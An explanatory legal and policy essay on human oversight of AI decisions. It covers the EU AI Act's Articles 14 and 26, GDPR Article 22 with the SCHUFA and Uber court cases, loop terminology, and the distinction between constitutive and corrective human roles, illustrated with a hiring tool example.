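# Human oversight in AI law and the causal roles people play in AI decisions

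## What the EU AI Act requires and the terms used for human involvement

Human oversight of AI means that people monitor an AI system while it is working and intervene when it goes wrong or is about to. It is one of the main safeguards in AI law. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. The EU's older data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts decisions about people that are based on automated processing alone. Neither law specifies exactly what the person has to do, and lawyers, engineers and psychologists have since given different answers, often using the same terms.

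Suppose a company uses an AI system to score job applications. Two thousand people apply for a post, the system scores each of them out of 100, and the 1,200 who score below 40 get a rejection by email. The company states that a human is involved. It might mean that a recruiter has to press a button before any rejection goes out. It might mean that a recruiter can take names off the list between noon and six in the evening, when the emails go out automatically. Perhaps nobody looks at individual applications, but a manager reads a monthly table of rejection rates by age and sex and moves the threshold when something looks wrong. Or the manager may have picked the threshold in January and not thought about it since. The company could even mean the contractor who once sorted old CVs into good and bad ones to train the system.

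These arrangements have very different consequences for an applicant whose CV the system has misread. With the button, somebody has to click before she gets a rejection, but may do so without reading. With the six o'clock list, she depends on somebody noticing the mistake. With the monthly table, her rejection stands, though later applicants may do better. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), a study of hiring tools built on the language models behind chatbots, has a compliance checklist with two questions about who is responsible for the oversight (the developer, the recruiter or someone else) and at which stage it takes place (after each critical step or only at the end).

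The *decision process* is the whole chain of steps, carried out by machines and people, that turns an input such as a CV into an output such as a score, a recommendation or a rejection. Who has a part in the process depends on where we say it ends. The recruiter with the button has a part in it only if it ends with the email rather than the score.

### Providers, deployers and high-risk systems

The Act divides its duties mainly between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name (Article 3(3), reproduced on the *Article 26* page of artificialintelligenceact.eu). A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes (Article 3(4), quoted in a guide for companies by VDE, a German electrotechnical association). In the hiring case,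 the software firm is the provider and the company with the vacancy is the deployer. A company that builds and uses its own tool is both provider and deployer.

The oversight duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is on Annex III's list of sensitive uses, which includes recruitment, or because it is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated under the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines of 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant to classification, because it changes neither the system's purpose nor the area of its use. A hiring system would therefore remain high-risk even if a recruiter signed off every rejection, though her review could help meet the high-risk rules if she did it well enough.

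### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 is the central provision. Its first paragraph, in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems, with suitable interface tools, so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons" while they are in use. "Natural persons" in law means human beings, as opposed to companies. An AI model that monitors another therefore cannot be the overseer, though it may help a human overseer.

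This duty concerns the product. The provider must give its customers a system that people *can* oversee, but if a customer then never uses the oversight tools, the provider has not broken paragraph 1.

Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. In hiring, the obvious risk is discrimination. Providers have to consider both the intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". For example, a firm might sell a score as a help in choosing whom to interview, knowing that busy customers will use it to reject applicants without reading their applications. The paragraph singles out risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management, data quality and accuracy. The drafters therefore placed oversight after these other safeguards, which makes the overseer's job harder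 than it may look, because she is left with the errors the engineers did not manage to remove.

Paragraph 3 requires the measures to be commensurate with the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use. The provider must identify the measures and may use either or both of two types. It can build measures into the system before sale, when technically feasible, such as a screen that holds every rejection until someone releases it. It can also specify measures that are appropriate for the deployer to carry out, such as rereading a sample of rejected applications every week. If nothing is built in, the quality of the oversight depends on what the deployer does with the provider's instructions.

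Paragraph 4 has the most detail. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who do the overseeing are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) properly understand the system's capacities and limitations, and duly monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
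- (c) correctly interpret the output, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available;
- (d) decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in the system's operation, or halt it in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure.

*Automation bias*, in point (b), is the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a machine's output. A recruiter who sees "31 out of 100" before she opens a CV may well read it as a weak CV. Point (b) applies in particular to systems that supply information or recommendations for decisions that people take, so the drafters had in mind, among others, people who make the decision themselves with advice from a machine. But the standard is only awareness. A recruiter can know about automation bias and still show it, and point (b) does not require the provider to demonstrate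 that she is free of it.

Point (e) fits some systems better than others. A robot arm is in a safe state when it stands still, but a safe state is less clear for the scoring tool. Halting the tool prevents further wrong rejections but leaves two thousand people without an answer, and the provider has to decide in advance which outcome counts as safe.

It is easy to read more into Article 14 than it contains. The recruitment checklist includes, under paragraph 1, a question on whether the design keeps a human in control of *individual* decision-making processes, but paragraphs 1 to 4 contain no such condition. An overseer must be able to override the output in any particular situation, but these paragraphs do not oblige anyone to look at each case. Only paragraph 5, on remote biometric identification, makes separate human confirmation a condition of acting on a result. *Assessing High-Risk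 AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), which maps the Act's requirements to technical checks, also goes beyond the text by treating Article 14 as a rule that ultimate responsibility must remain with human operators. That may be a sensible principle, but the word "responsibility" does not occur in the article.

### What the deployer owes

Article 26(2), as given on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. In the hiring company, competence would include knowing what the score measures and what a good candidate for the post looks like. Authority would mean that the recruiter can reverse a rejection without first persuading a superior. Support presumably includes time. The recruiter can see the list of 1,200 rejections from noon to six, which gives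 her 18 seconds for each applicant if she does nothing else. The Act sets no minimum review time to compare this with.

Article 26 also requires deployers to use the system according to the provider's instructions and to monitor its operation on that basis. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk as defined in the Act, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. They must keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. Under paragraph 3, they remain free to organise their own resources when implementing the provider's oversight measures.

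The legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* (In Principle) argues that deployers must have their systems overseen, although no provision of the Act says so outright. Read literally, Article 26(2) settles only *who* should do the overseeing whenever it happens, so a deployer might conclude that oversight is optional. The commentary gives good arguments against this reading. Article 26(1) binds deployers to the instructions for use, which must set out the oversight measures under Article 13(3)(d). Certain deployers must also describe how they implement oversight when they assess the system's impact on fundamental rights under Article 27, which would make little sense if oversight were optional. The recitals, the explanatory statements at the head of the Act, present oversight as necessary to mitigate risk. However, the argument based on the instructions is weak where they are poor.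 A negligent provider may write nothing useful about oversight, and the deployer's duty then rests on Article 26(2) and the Act's general purpose.

### What "effective" means

The most important undefined word is "effectively" in Article 14(1). The article sets no maximum error rate for overseers, no minimum share of wrong outputs they must catch, and no method for measuring either. Its other qualifiers ("commensurate", "appropriate and proportionate") make the standard depend on the circumstances but don't specify it for any of them.

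Researchers have tried to define effective human oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer, Miller and colleagues, 2026) says that it "reduces occurrence and severity of harms", and counts the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those of the AI. For example, a recruiter who can override any score might use that power to help a good applicant who was scored badly, or to help a friend's son. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) requires a *substantial* reduction of AI-induced risks, but concedes that it is difficult to say how much is enough when there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

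Both proposals follow the aim in Article 14(2) closely, but they leave much unsettled, including the baseline for measuring a reduction. The baseline could be the same system with nobody watching, or a recruiter working without the system. These two comparisons can give opposite results for the same company.

Article 96, as amended in 2026, provides for Commission guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 and Articles 25 and 26, including both oversight provisions. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover the earlier question of which systems are high-risk and say that further guidelines on the requirements will follow. They also state that such guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

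### When the duties begin

As of December 2026, Articles 14 and 26 do not yet apply. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but a few days earlier an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI), postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, including the hiring tool, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the articles because technical standards and other guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up the competent authorities.

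Parliament approved the amending law on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council adopted it on 29 June at a meeting in Luxembourg, according to the Council of the European Union's *Voting result* (2026). The official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the same two dates in a footnote. The two presidents signed the law on 8 July, and it was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026, says both institutions adopted the law on 29 May 2026, which must be a mistake. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, dates the adoption to Parliament's vote in June, which is defensible as shorthand, though the Council had not yet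 acted.

Raposo also considers the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks that Brussels mostly gained time. This is largely true for human oversight. The list of amendments skips from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27, so the amendments leave the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged. The Commission's consolidated text, which marks altered passages, marks none in Article 14.

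Some changes elsewhere do affect how far the two articles reach:

- A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for AI in regulated products, where the product law already gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details.
- Machinery has moved out of the direct reach of these requirements. The Commission must instead write matching ones into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
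- Article 4, on AI literacy, now obliges providers and deployers to take measures that *support the development* of their staff's literacy, and expressly does not oblige them to guarantee any particular level. The stricter wording on overseers' competence in Article 26(2) stands.
- Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly. Where a system is intended for public authorities, its provider and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

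The last of these could matter a lot. If the software firm sells its scoring tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design, further units of the same type and model can be sold afterwards without meeting Article 14.

### Where "in the loop" comes from

Article 14 does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", although people often use it to explain the article. The loop was originally a control loop, a cycle in which someone or something measures a quantity, compares it with a target, makes an adjustment and measures again. A worker who keeps the liquid in a tank at a set level by watching a gauge and turning a valve is in the loop, because the valve does not move without her. Sheridan writes in *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* that computers began to take over such loops in the late 1950s and operators moved to monitoring them, a role engineers call supervisory control.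 In *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe army operators who supervise several uninhabited air and ground vehicles and only occasionally control them by hand.

The debate on autonomous weapons made three terms for human involvement familiar. *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic that argues for a ban on such weapons, sorts robotic weapons by how much humans are involved. A human-*in*-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human-*on*-the-loop weapon can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and a human-*out-of*-the-loop weapon can do so without any human input or interaction.

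People were already using the labels differently at that point. Human Rights Watch wanted to ban "fully autonomous" weapons, including those with a human on the loop whose supervision is so limited that they are effectively out of the loop. A US Defense Department directive of the same year used the term "autonomous weapon system", which also covers human-supervised weapons, according to a review by Human Rights Watch (2013). Human Rights Watch therefore classified weapons by how good the supervision was, while the directive classified them by what they could do with or without a supervisor. *Losing Humanity* also quotes Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favoured such weapons but thought an override useless if the operator were "merely a rubber stamp".

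The vocabulary reached EU policy through the 2019 ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up and whose work the recitals of the AI Act cite. According to *In Principle*, the guidelines distinguish between people in the loop, on the loop and *in command*. People in command decide whether and when to use a system at all. Current usage is even looser. The 2025 mapping of the Act to technical checks lists "manual override", the ability of an operator to take control at any time, under "human in the loop", although it would count as "on the loop" in *Losing Humanity*. Baum and Laux complain that computer scientists use "in the loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

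### Levels of automation

Engineers had a scale with finer distinctions than the three labels. The ten-step scale used in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) goes back to earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. Applied to the hiring case, the ten steps are as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the recruiter does all the work |
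| 2 | Lists every available option |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the recruiter approves |
| 6 | Gives the recruiter a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the recruiter |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the recruiter if she asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the recruiter only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Acts on its own and takes no account of the recruiter |

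Parasuraman and colleagues also separated four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. Each has its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. A single number couldn't describe how automated a hiring tool is if it collects and scores CVs without human help, only recommends whom to reject, and leaves the recruiter to write the letters.

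The scale orders arrangements by how much the machine does, which can hide a difference that matters for oversight. If the recruiter goes home ill at lunchtime, no rejections go out at level 5, but all 1,200 go out at level 6. The two levels are only one step apart on the scale, but Baum and Laux take this to be a change in the kind of role she has. They use this difference to distinguish a constitutive role, which the process cannot do without, from a corrective one.

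### Describing a role and judging it

Much of the confusion over these terms comes from using the same word for a descriptive category and a normative requirement. A *descriptive category* states what a person causally does in a process, however well she does it. "The recruiter can take a name off the list before six" is a description, true of a careful recruiter and of one who never opens the list. A *normative requirement* is a standard that the person or the system ought to meet, such as competence, authority or an effective reduction of risk. When Human Rights Watch counted badly supervised weapons as out of the loop, it included a judgement about the quality of supervision in what looked like a description.

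Article 14(4) mixes the two kinds. The powers in points (d) and (e), to override an output and to stop the system, are almost purely descriptive, and an inspector with access to the software could check in an afternoon whether the buttons exist and work. Points (a) and (c) add adverbs, requiring that overseers be able to *properly* understand the system, *duly* monitor it and *correctly* interpret its output. An inspector can't tell from the software's settings whether a recruiter with 18 seconds per applicant can do any of that.

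Baum and Laux hold that the right causal position is typically necessary for effective oversight but never enough by itself, and that assessing compliance first requires clear descriptive categories. The last claim seems right for the powers in (d) and (e), since nobody can judge how well a recruiter uses a veto before knowing whether she has one. It is less obvious for the standard of effectiveness, which an authority could in principle test without settling whether the recruiter was in the loop or on the loop. The authority could give the company a few hundred applications with known errors and count how many wrong rejections reach the applicants.

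## The view that a person must take part in the decision

Some people think a person should have a constitutive role in every decision that seriously affects someone's life, so that no rejection, loan refusal or dismissal can happen without that person. On their view, a company that is hiring owes applicants a human reader whatever its system's error rate. An authority that plants errors in the system learns how many applicants would be wrongly rejected, but not whether anybody read the applications.

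### Why a person should be inside each decision

The argument from dignity starts from how credit scoring works, as the EU's highest court, the CJEU, described it in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The agency assigns a person to a group of people with comparable characteristics and predicts that she will behave as they did. An applicant with a low score is therefore penalised for what strangers did, whereas someone who reads her file can at least look at what she has done herself. Sceptics will answer that recruiters also judge people by the groups they belong to, and that an applicant might sensibly prefer an accurate score to a prejudiced reader. That seems right as far as it goes. The dignity argument only supports review by a reader who really considers the individual, not one who clicks through a list.

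A more practical reason to involve a person is that unusual cases can depend on facts missing from the data. *Better together* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025), a legal study of oversight and fairness in the AI Act, gives the example of a teacher whose student keeps failing. She talks to the student and learns of an undiagnosed learning disability, or of siblings who need care at home, and can then extend a deadline or arrange tutoring. A better model trained on the same marks would not find these causes, because the marks don't record them. A machine could ask the student the same questions, but Corrêa and colleagues would reply that empathy is distinctly human, so their argument depends on more than missing information.

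Supporters of this view also want someone to be accountable for the result. An AI system has no legal personhood, so it cannot compensate a victim or be deterred by the prospect of paying damages. If a doctor has to confirm an AI diagnosis, the doctor can be held responsible when the diagnosis harms the patient. But the hospital can be sued anyway, and a rule that blames whoever last confirmed the output could make a scapegoat of a junior employee who had no real chance to disagree.

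Finally, the affected person needs someone who can listen to an objection that the designers did not foresee and act on it. A rejected applicant who can show that the system misread her degree cannot get the decision reconsidered by replying to an automated email.

Not all of these reasons require a person to take part in the original decision. A manager who had no part in it can still answer for it and hear an objection afterwards. The case for involving a person in the decision itself is strongest when people are unlikely to object because they don't know that a machine misjudged them, or when the harm begins at once. A driver who loses access to a ride-hailing app stops earning that day, and a successful complaint three weeks later comes too late to help with that week's rent.

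### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 is the EU provision closest to this view. Its first paragraph gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or similarly significantly affects them. The CJEU treats this paragraph as a prohibition in principle, which a company can breach even if nobody complains, although the word "right" suggests that a person has to invoke it. Recital 71 gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and e-recruiting "without any human intervention". The hiring company's 1,200 rejections are close to the second example if nobody looks at them before the emails go out.

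A fully automated decision is allowed only if it is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the company may use especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, only under narrow conditions. The hiring company might argue that automation is necessary for entering into an employment contract because it can't handle two thousand applications any other way. It would have to explain why its recruiters could not read them.

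A company that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must also include suitable safeguards, and the CJEU counts the same three rights among them.

Article 22 therefore involves people at two points. If a person takes part before the decision, it might not count as solely automated, in which case Article 22 does not apply. If the decision is solely automated but falls under an exception, a person must be available afterwards to anyone who asks. Baum and Laux note that lawyers widely read the article as demanding a human in the loop. That reading fits the general prohibition, but the right to human intervention is closer to a corrective role, because the person gets involved only after the automated decision.

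### SCHUFA: when the score is already the decision

In the leading case, a woman whom the court calls OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the deletion of entries she considered wrong. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), an analysis of the ruling, SCHUFA told her that her score was 85.96% and outlined its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that it only informed its clients, who made the actual decisions.

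OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in 2018, lost, and appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions covered by Article 22. The court saw a gap in this protection if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. OQ could then get no explanation from SCHUFA, which knew the logic but claimed to decide nothing, or from the lender, which did not know the logic. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

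On 7 December 2023 the CJEU held that it could. It went through three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was a form of profiling, and the question from Wiesbaden already described it as automated.
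- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. Here the court relied on Wiesbaden's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

Since the score played a "determining role" in the granting of credit, producing it was itself a decision under Article 22. The court added that treating the score as mere preparation would make the article easy to circumvent. The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal as such, because SCHUFA could still rely on an exception. The Wiesbaden court had to examine whether German law supplied a valid one.

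On this reasoning, a later human step loses much of its legal value. Suppose a bank employee has to sign every refusal. She is in the loop in Baum and Laux's terms, because a mandatory sign-off is a gate "however routine". But if she nearly always follows the score, the agency has already made the decision that counts under Article 22. Law360's legal news report *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks did not help, because the people there were following the scores. In the judgment itself, the court infers the importance of the score from the outcome and does not examine what bank staff did.

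This inference has a weakness, because a bank would refuse low scorers at the same high rate whether its staff deferred to the score or checked each file carefully and found that the score was right. The CJEU did not need to distinguish these explanations because it took the Wiesbaden court's finding as given, but a national court would have to if the bank before it was diligent.

Verfassungsblog raises a further difficulty. Whether a score is a decision now appears to depend on how the buyer uses it, so the same score could be a decision at one bank and advice at another. But the agency must inform people before it processes their data, when it can't know how landlords, employers or insurers will use the result. *To Score Is to Decide* suggests treating every credit agency score as a decision. That would be easier to apply, but it would also extend Article 22 to scores that a person considers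 carefully before deciding.

### Uber and Ola: what the reviewers did

On 4 April 2023, eight months before SCHUFA, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave three linked judgments on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. It looked closely at the humans in the process, which nobody did in SCHUFA. The drivers came from London, and a trade union, the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), supported them.

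One of the judgments concerned four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber argued that people had made the decisions. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of Uber's operational risk team then took the final step. Internal protocols required them to examine other facts and circumstances as well as the software's findings. WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first-instance case, adds that the two employees had to be unanimous. On paper, this is a strong arrangement, and stricter than having a single recruiter press a button.

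The first court accepted the defence. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), a London barristers' chambers, reports that the appeal court rejected it. Uber said that its risk team in Kraków had investigated each case by hand, but the court found that Uber had not shown this was "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation from WageIndicator's *April 2023*). The judges had no examples or figures showing that the team had contacted drivers after a temporary block and then decided their cases on the basis of a conversation. The court found that the decisions about three of the four drivers had been solely automated.

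The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account, and the court thought this made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview is good evidence that somebody considered the individual, and it gives the driver a chance to object. It is weaker evidence that the interviewer was open to persuasion, because the decision could already have been made. An employee could also consider a case carefully without an interview, by studying the file.

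Perhaps the most important feature of the case is that Uber had to supply the evidence. The drivers could not see what happened in Kraków, and they won because Uber, which could, failed to explain how its employees had influenced the outcome. If the court had accepted the protocols without that explanation, two names on a form would have been enough to show that people took part in the decision.

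The classification also affected the drivers' right to an explanation. The drivers had asked how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated the probability of fraud. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* ("Explain it to me one more time"), a Dutch case note, reports that the court granted most of the requests and ordered the companies to disclose the factors and their relative weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. The Austrian data protection authority had granted such a request in 2020 even though the decision was not fully automated, and Metikoš prefers that reading.

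In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had not complied with the order in the case of two drivers, and Uber had to pay €584,000 in penalties, according to the union ADCU.

The largest sanction came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022. CNIL, the French authority, cooperated in the case. Its notice *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. "These decisions should first have been reviewed by a human," the Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). Uber replied that suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated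 permanent deactivation, according to a Reuters text republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Uber has appealed, and as of October 2026 no court had given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

### Tests for meaningful involvement

The Amsterdam court could draw on guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, last revised in February 2018. The guidelines require human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. If a machine in effect produces a recommendation, and a person reviews it and takes other factors into account in the final decision, that decision is not solely automated (guidelines quoted in Zwenne 2022, lecture slides, Leiden University).

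Authority, like the override powers in Article 14(4), is fairly easy to check. It is much harder to establish whether the reviewer considered other factors, because this concerns what she did in a particular case. If she saw only the score and a name, she had no other factors to consider, but an open CV on her screen does not prove she weighed it.

The United Kingdom put the idea into statute with the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 of the UK GDPR with new Articles 22A to 22D. Under these articles, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision came about through profiling. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", but ministers can specify in regulations which cases count. The UK's data protection regulator, the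 Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had already set out similar conditions in its guidance on AI. Reviewers must take an active part, have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and weigh it together with other factors.

The UK Act makes it harder for a company to avoid having a decision classed as "solely automated", but places fewer restrictions on decisions in that class. Except where the most sensitive kinds of data are involved, a company may now generally automate significant decisions if it informs people and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. British law has thus moved from requiring human involvement before a decision towards requiring that it be available afterwards.

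The European Commission proposed a smaller step in the same direction in November 2025. Its omnibus proposal on data law, which is separate from the AI omnibus that postponed Articles 14 and 26, would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which fully automated decisions are allowed. The contract exception would apply even if a person could have made the decision, so the hiring company would no longer have to explain why its recruiters couldn't read the applications.

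### The nominal human

The main objection to a rule like Article 22 is that companies can avoid it too easily. The rule applies when no person takes part in the decision, so a company has a reason to add one, and the least expensive person to add is one who approves everything. In the hiring case, a recruiter who spends ten minutes on each of the 1,200 rejections needs 200 hours, or five working weeks. A recruiter who clicks to approve one every two seconds needs forty minutes. If either kind of review takes the rejections outside Article 22, few companies will pay for the five-week review.

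In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) adapt the term "greenwashing" to describe how people use the phrase "human in the loop" to put a system in the best possible light without saying what the human does. They think the image of a loop makes this easier. A loan decision lacks the return path of a real control loop, so we can't tell from the phrase "in the loop" what the person sees or when she can act. They advise readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

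They find the same incentive outside the GDPR. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to say that a human played a role in theirs. They also cite the legal scholar Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability" for the harm.

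*Humanwashing* overstates what people lose when a company adds a human reviewer, however. Wilson and colleagues write that the right of access in Article 15 applies only to solely automated decisions, and suggest that the GDPR does not protect people from decisions with some human involvement. Only the right to information about the system's logic, in Article 15(1)(h), has that limit, and the Austrian authority disputes even that. A rejected applicant can ask for a copy of her data whether a person or a system made the decision. The GDPR's general duties of fairness, accuracy and lawful processing also apply with or without a reviewer. The paper does not count how many companies have added a nominal reviewer. It identifies an incentive to do so and proposes surveys and workplace observation to find out how these reviewers behave.

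New York City's hiring law provides some indirect evidence. Local Law 144 requires employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decisions. The city's rules define this narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer who maintains that its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several can conclude that it needs no audit. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. These low numbers are consistent with employers using the narrow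 definition to opt out, but some of the 391 may not have used such tools at all, and others may have ignored the law. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, which is a serious defect in a law meant to inform candidates.

### How far a "meaningful" test closes the gap

Defenders of Article 22 can reply that nominal human review no longer works, because a company that pays for it still risks falling under the prohibition. Uber lost even though it had two reviewers, a unanimity rule and written protocols. Under SCHUFA, a court can look past the last person in the chain to the score that person follows.

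The reply works well against pure rubber-stamping, provided that someone brings a case. A union supported the London drivers, and a human rights league supported the French drivers. A rejected job applicant usually has neither, and may not even know she was scored. If she asks, the company can tell her that a recruiter reviewed her application, and she can't check this without access to its records.

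This view is less convincing where the reviewer does some real work. Some recruiters read nothing and others spend ten minutes on each file, but many skim, look twice at scores near the threshold and occasionally overturn a rejection. Article 22 treats their decisions as either solely automated or not, so a small difference in diligence can determine whether an applicant has all of its protections or none. Metikoš points out that an algorithm can play a crucial assisting role even when a person makes the final decision, and that people then have the same interest in an explanation. SCHUFA covers only those cases in which the person relies strongly enough on the score.

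There are also decisions in which nobody could meaningfully take part. A class action against Uber in the Netherlands, described in a document on Rechtspraak.nl, the website of the Dutch courts, claims that the company breaches Article 22 by setting drivers' pay and allocating rides without human intervention. No court has upheld the claim. If one did, Uber could hardly have a person review each ride before assigning it to a driver. It would have to rely on an exception or change how it allocates rides, and in either case any human involvement would come before or after the individual decision.

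A reviewer who passes every test may still be wrong. Whether Article 22 applies depends on whether she really took part in the decision, and the article sets no standard for how often she must be right. Experiments on over-reliance suggest that even attentive people follow bad advice from machines. A recruiter could read all 1,200 applications carefully and agree with the score each time because it had shaped her first impression, and the company would still be fully outside Article 22. An oversight duty such as Article 14 of the AI Act, which applies whether or not a person takes the decision, may protect applicants better against over-reliance.

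## The view that oversight is a corrective role outside the decision

Kevin Baum of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and Johann Laux of the Oxford Internet Institute distinguish a duty to oversee a system from a duty to take part in its decisions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, they define the two roles by what a person causally contributes while the system is running. Someone in a constitutive role supplies a step that the decision requires, whereas someone in a corrective role stands outside the decision and can change its course. Baum and Laux argue that oversight always involves a corrective role. This is surprising because many people would regard a mandatory human signature as the strictest form of oversight.

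They keep the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" but no longer explain them with the picture of a loop. Wilson and colleagues also distrust that picture and add that it blurs the difference between controlling a process and receiving information about it.

### The default chain

Suppose a bank uses an AI system for small consumer loans. The system processes 300 applications a day and marks each one for approval or refusal. A loan officer also handles these applications. We can identify her role by asking what would change if she stayed home for a day.

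If no applicant gets an answer in her absence because every letter needs her signature, her role is constitutive, meaning that the process can't produce an effective output without her. The system still marks applications while she is away, but a mark in a database isn't an effective output because it doesn't grant or refuse anyone a loan until she signs.

If the letters go out as usual, her role is corrective provided she could have prevented, changed or overridden some of the decisions had she been at work. If she can follow the decisions on a screen but cannot affect them, she has neither role, however closely she watches.

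A process's default chain is the course it takes when nobody outside it intervenes. A person in a constitutive role is part of this chain. Baum and Laux compare a person in a constitutive role to a gate, and a person in a corrective role to a switch that somebody can pull.

One bank might require the officer to approve every letter before it goes out, while another gives her an hour to veto it. She can stop any refusal at either bank, and if she reads and agrees with every letter, applicants receive the same letters from both. But if she does nothing, the first bank holds the letter back and the second sends it. That difference remains even if the veto window lasts a week or she approves each letter in one second. This is why Baum and Laux treat the two roles as different in kind.

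The difference matters when the officer is short of time. Suppose 15 of the 300 decisions are wrong, scattered at random, and she needs a minute for each file. In her one-hour window she can read 60 files, which will contain about three of the errors, and the other twelve or so will go out. With mandatory approval she needs five hours and many applicants wait longer, but no error reaches anybody before she has had a chance to see it. A bank can probably accept that delay, but the designer of an emergency brake could not, and would rather have a person who can override the brake than one who has to approve it.

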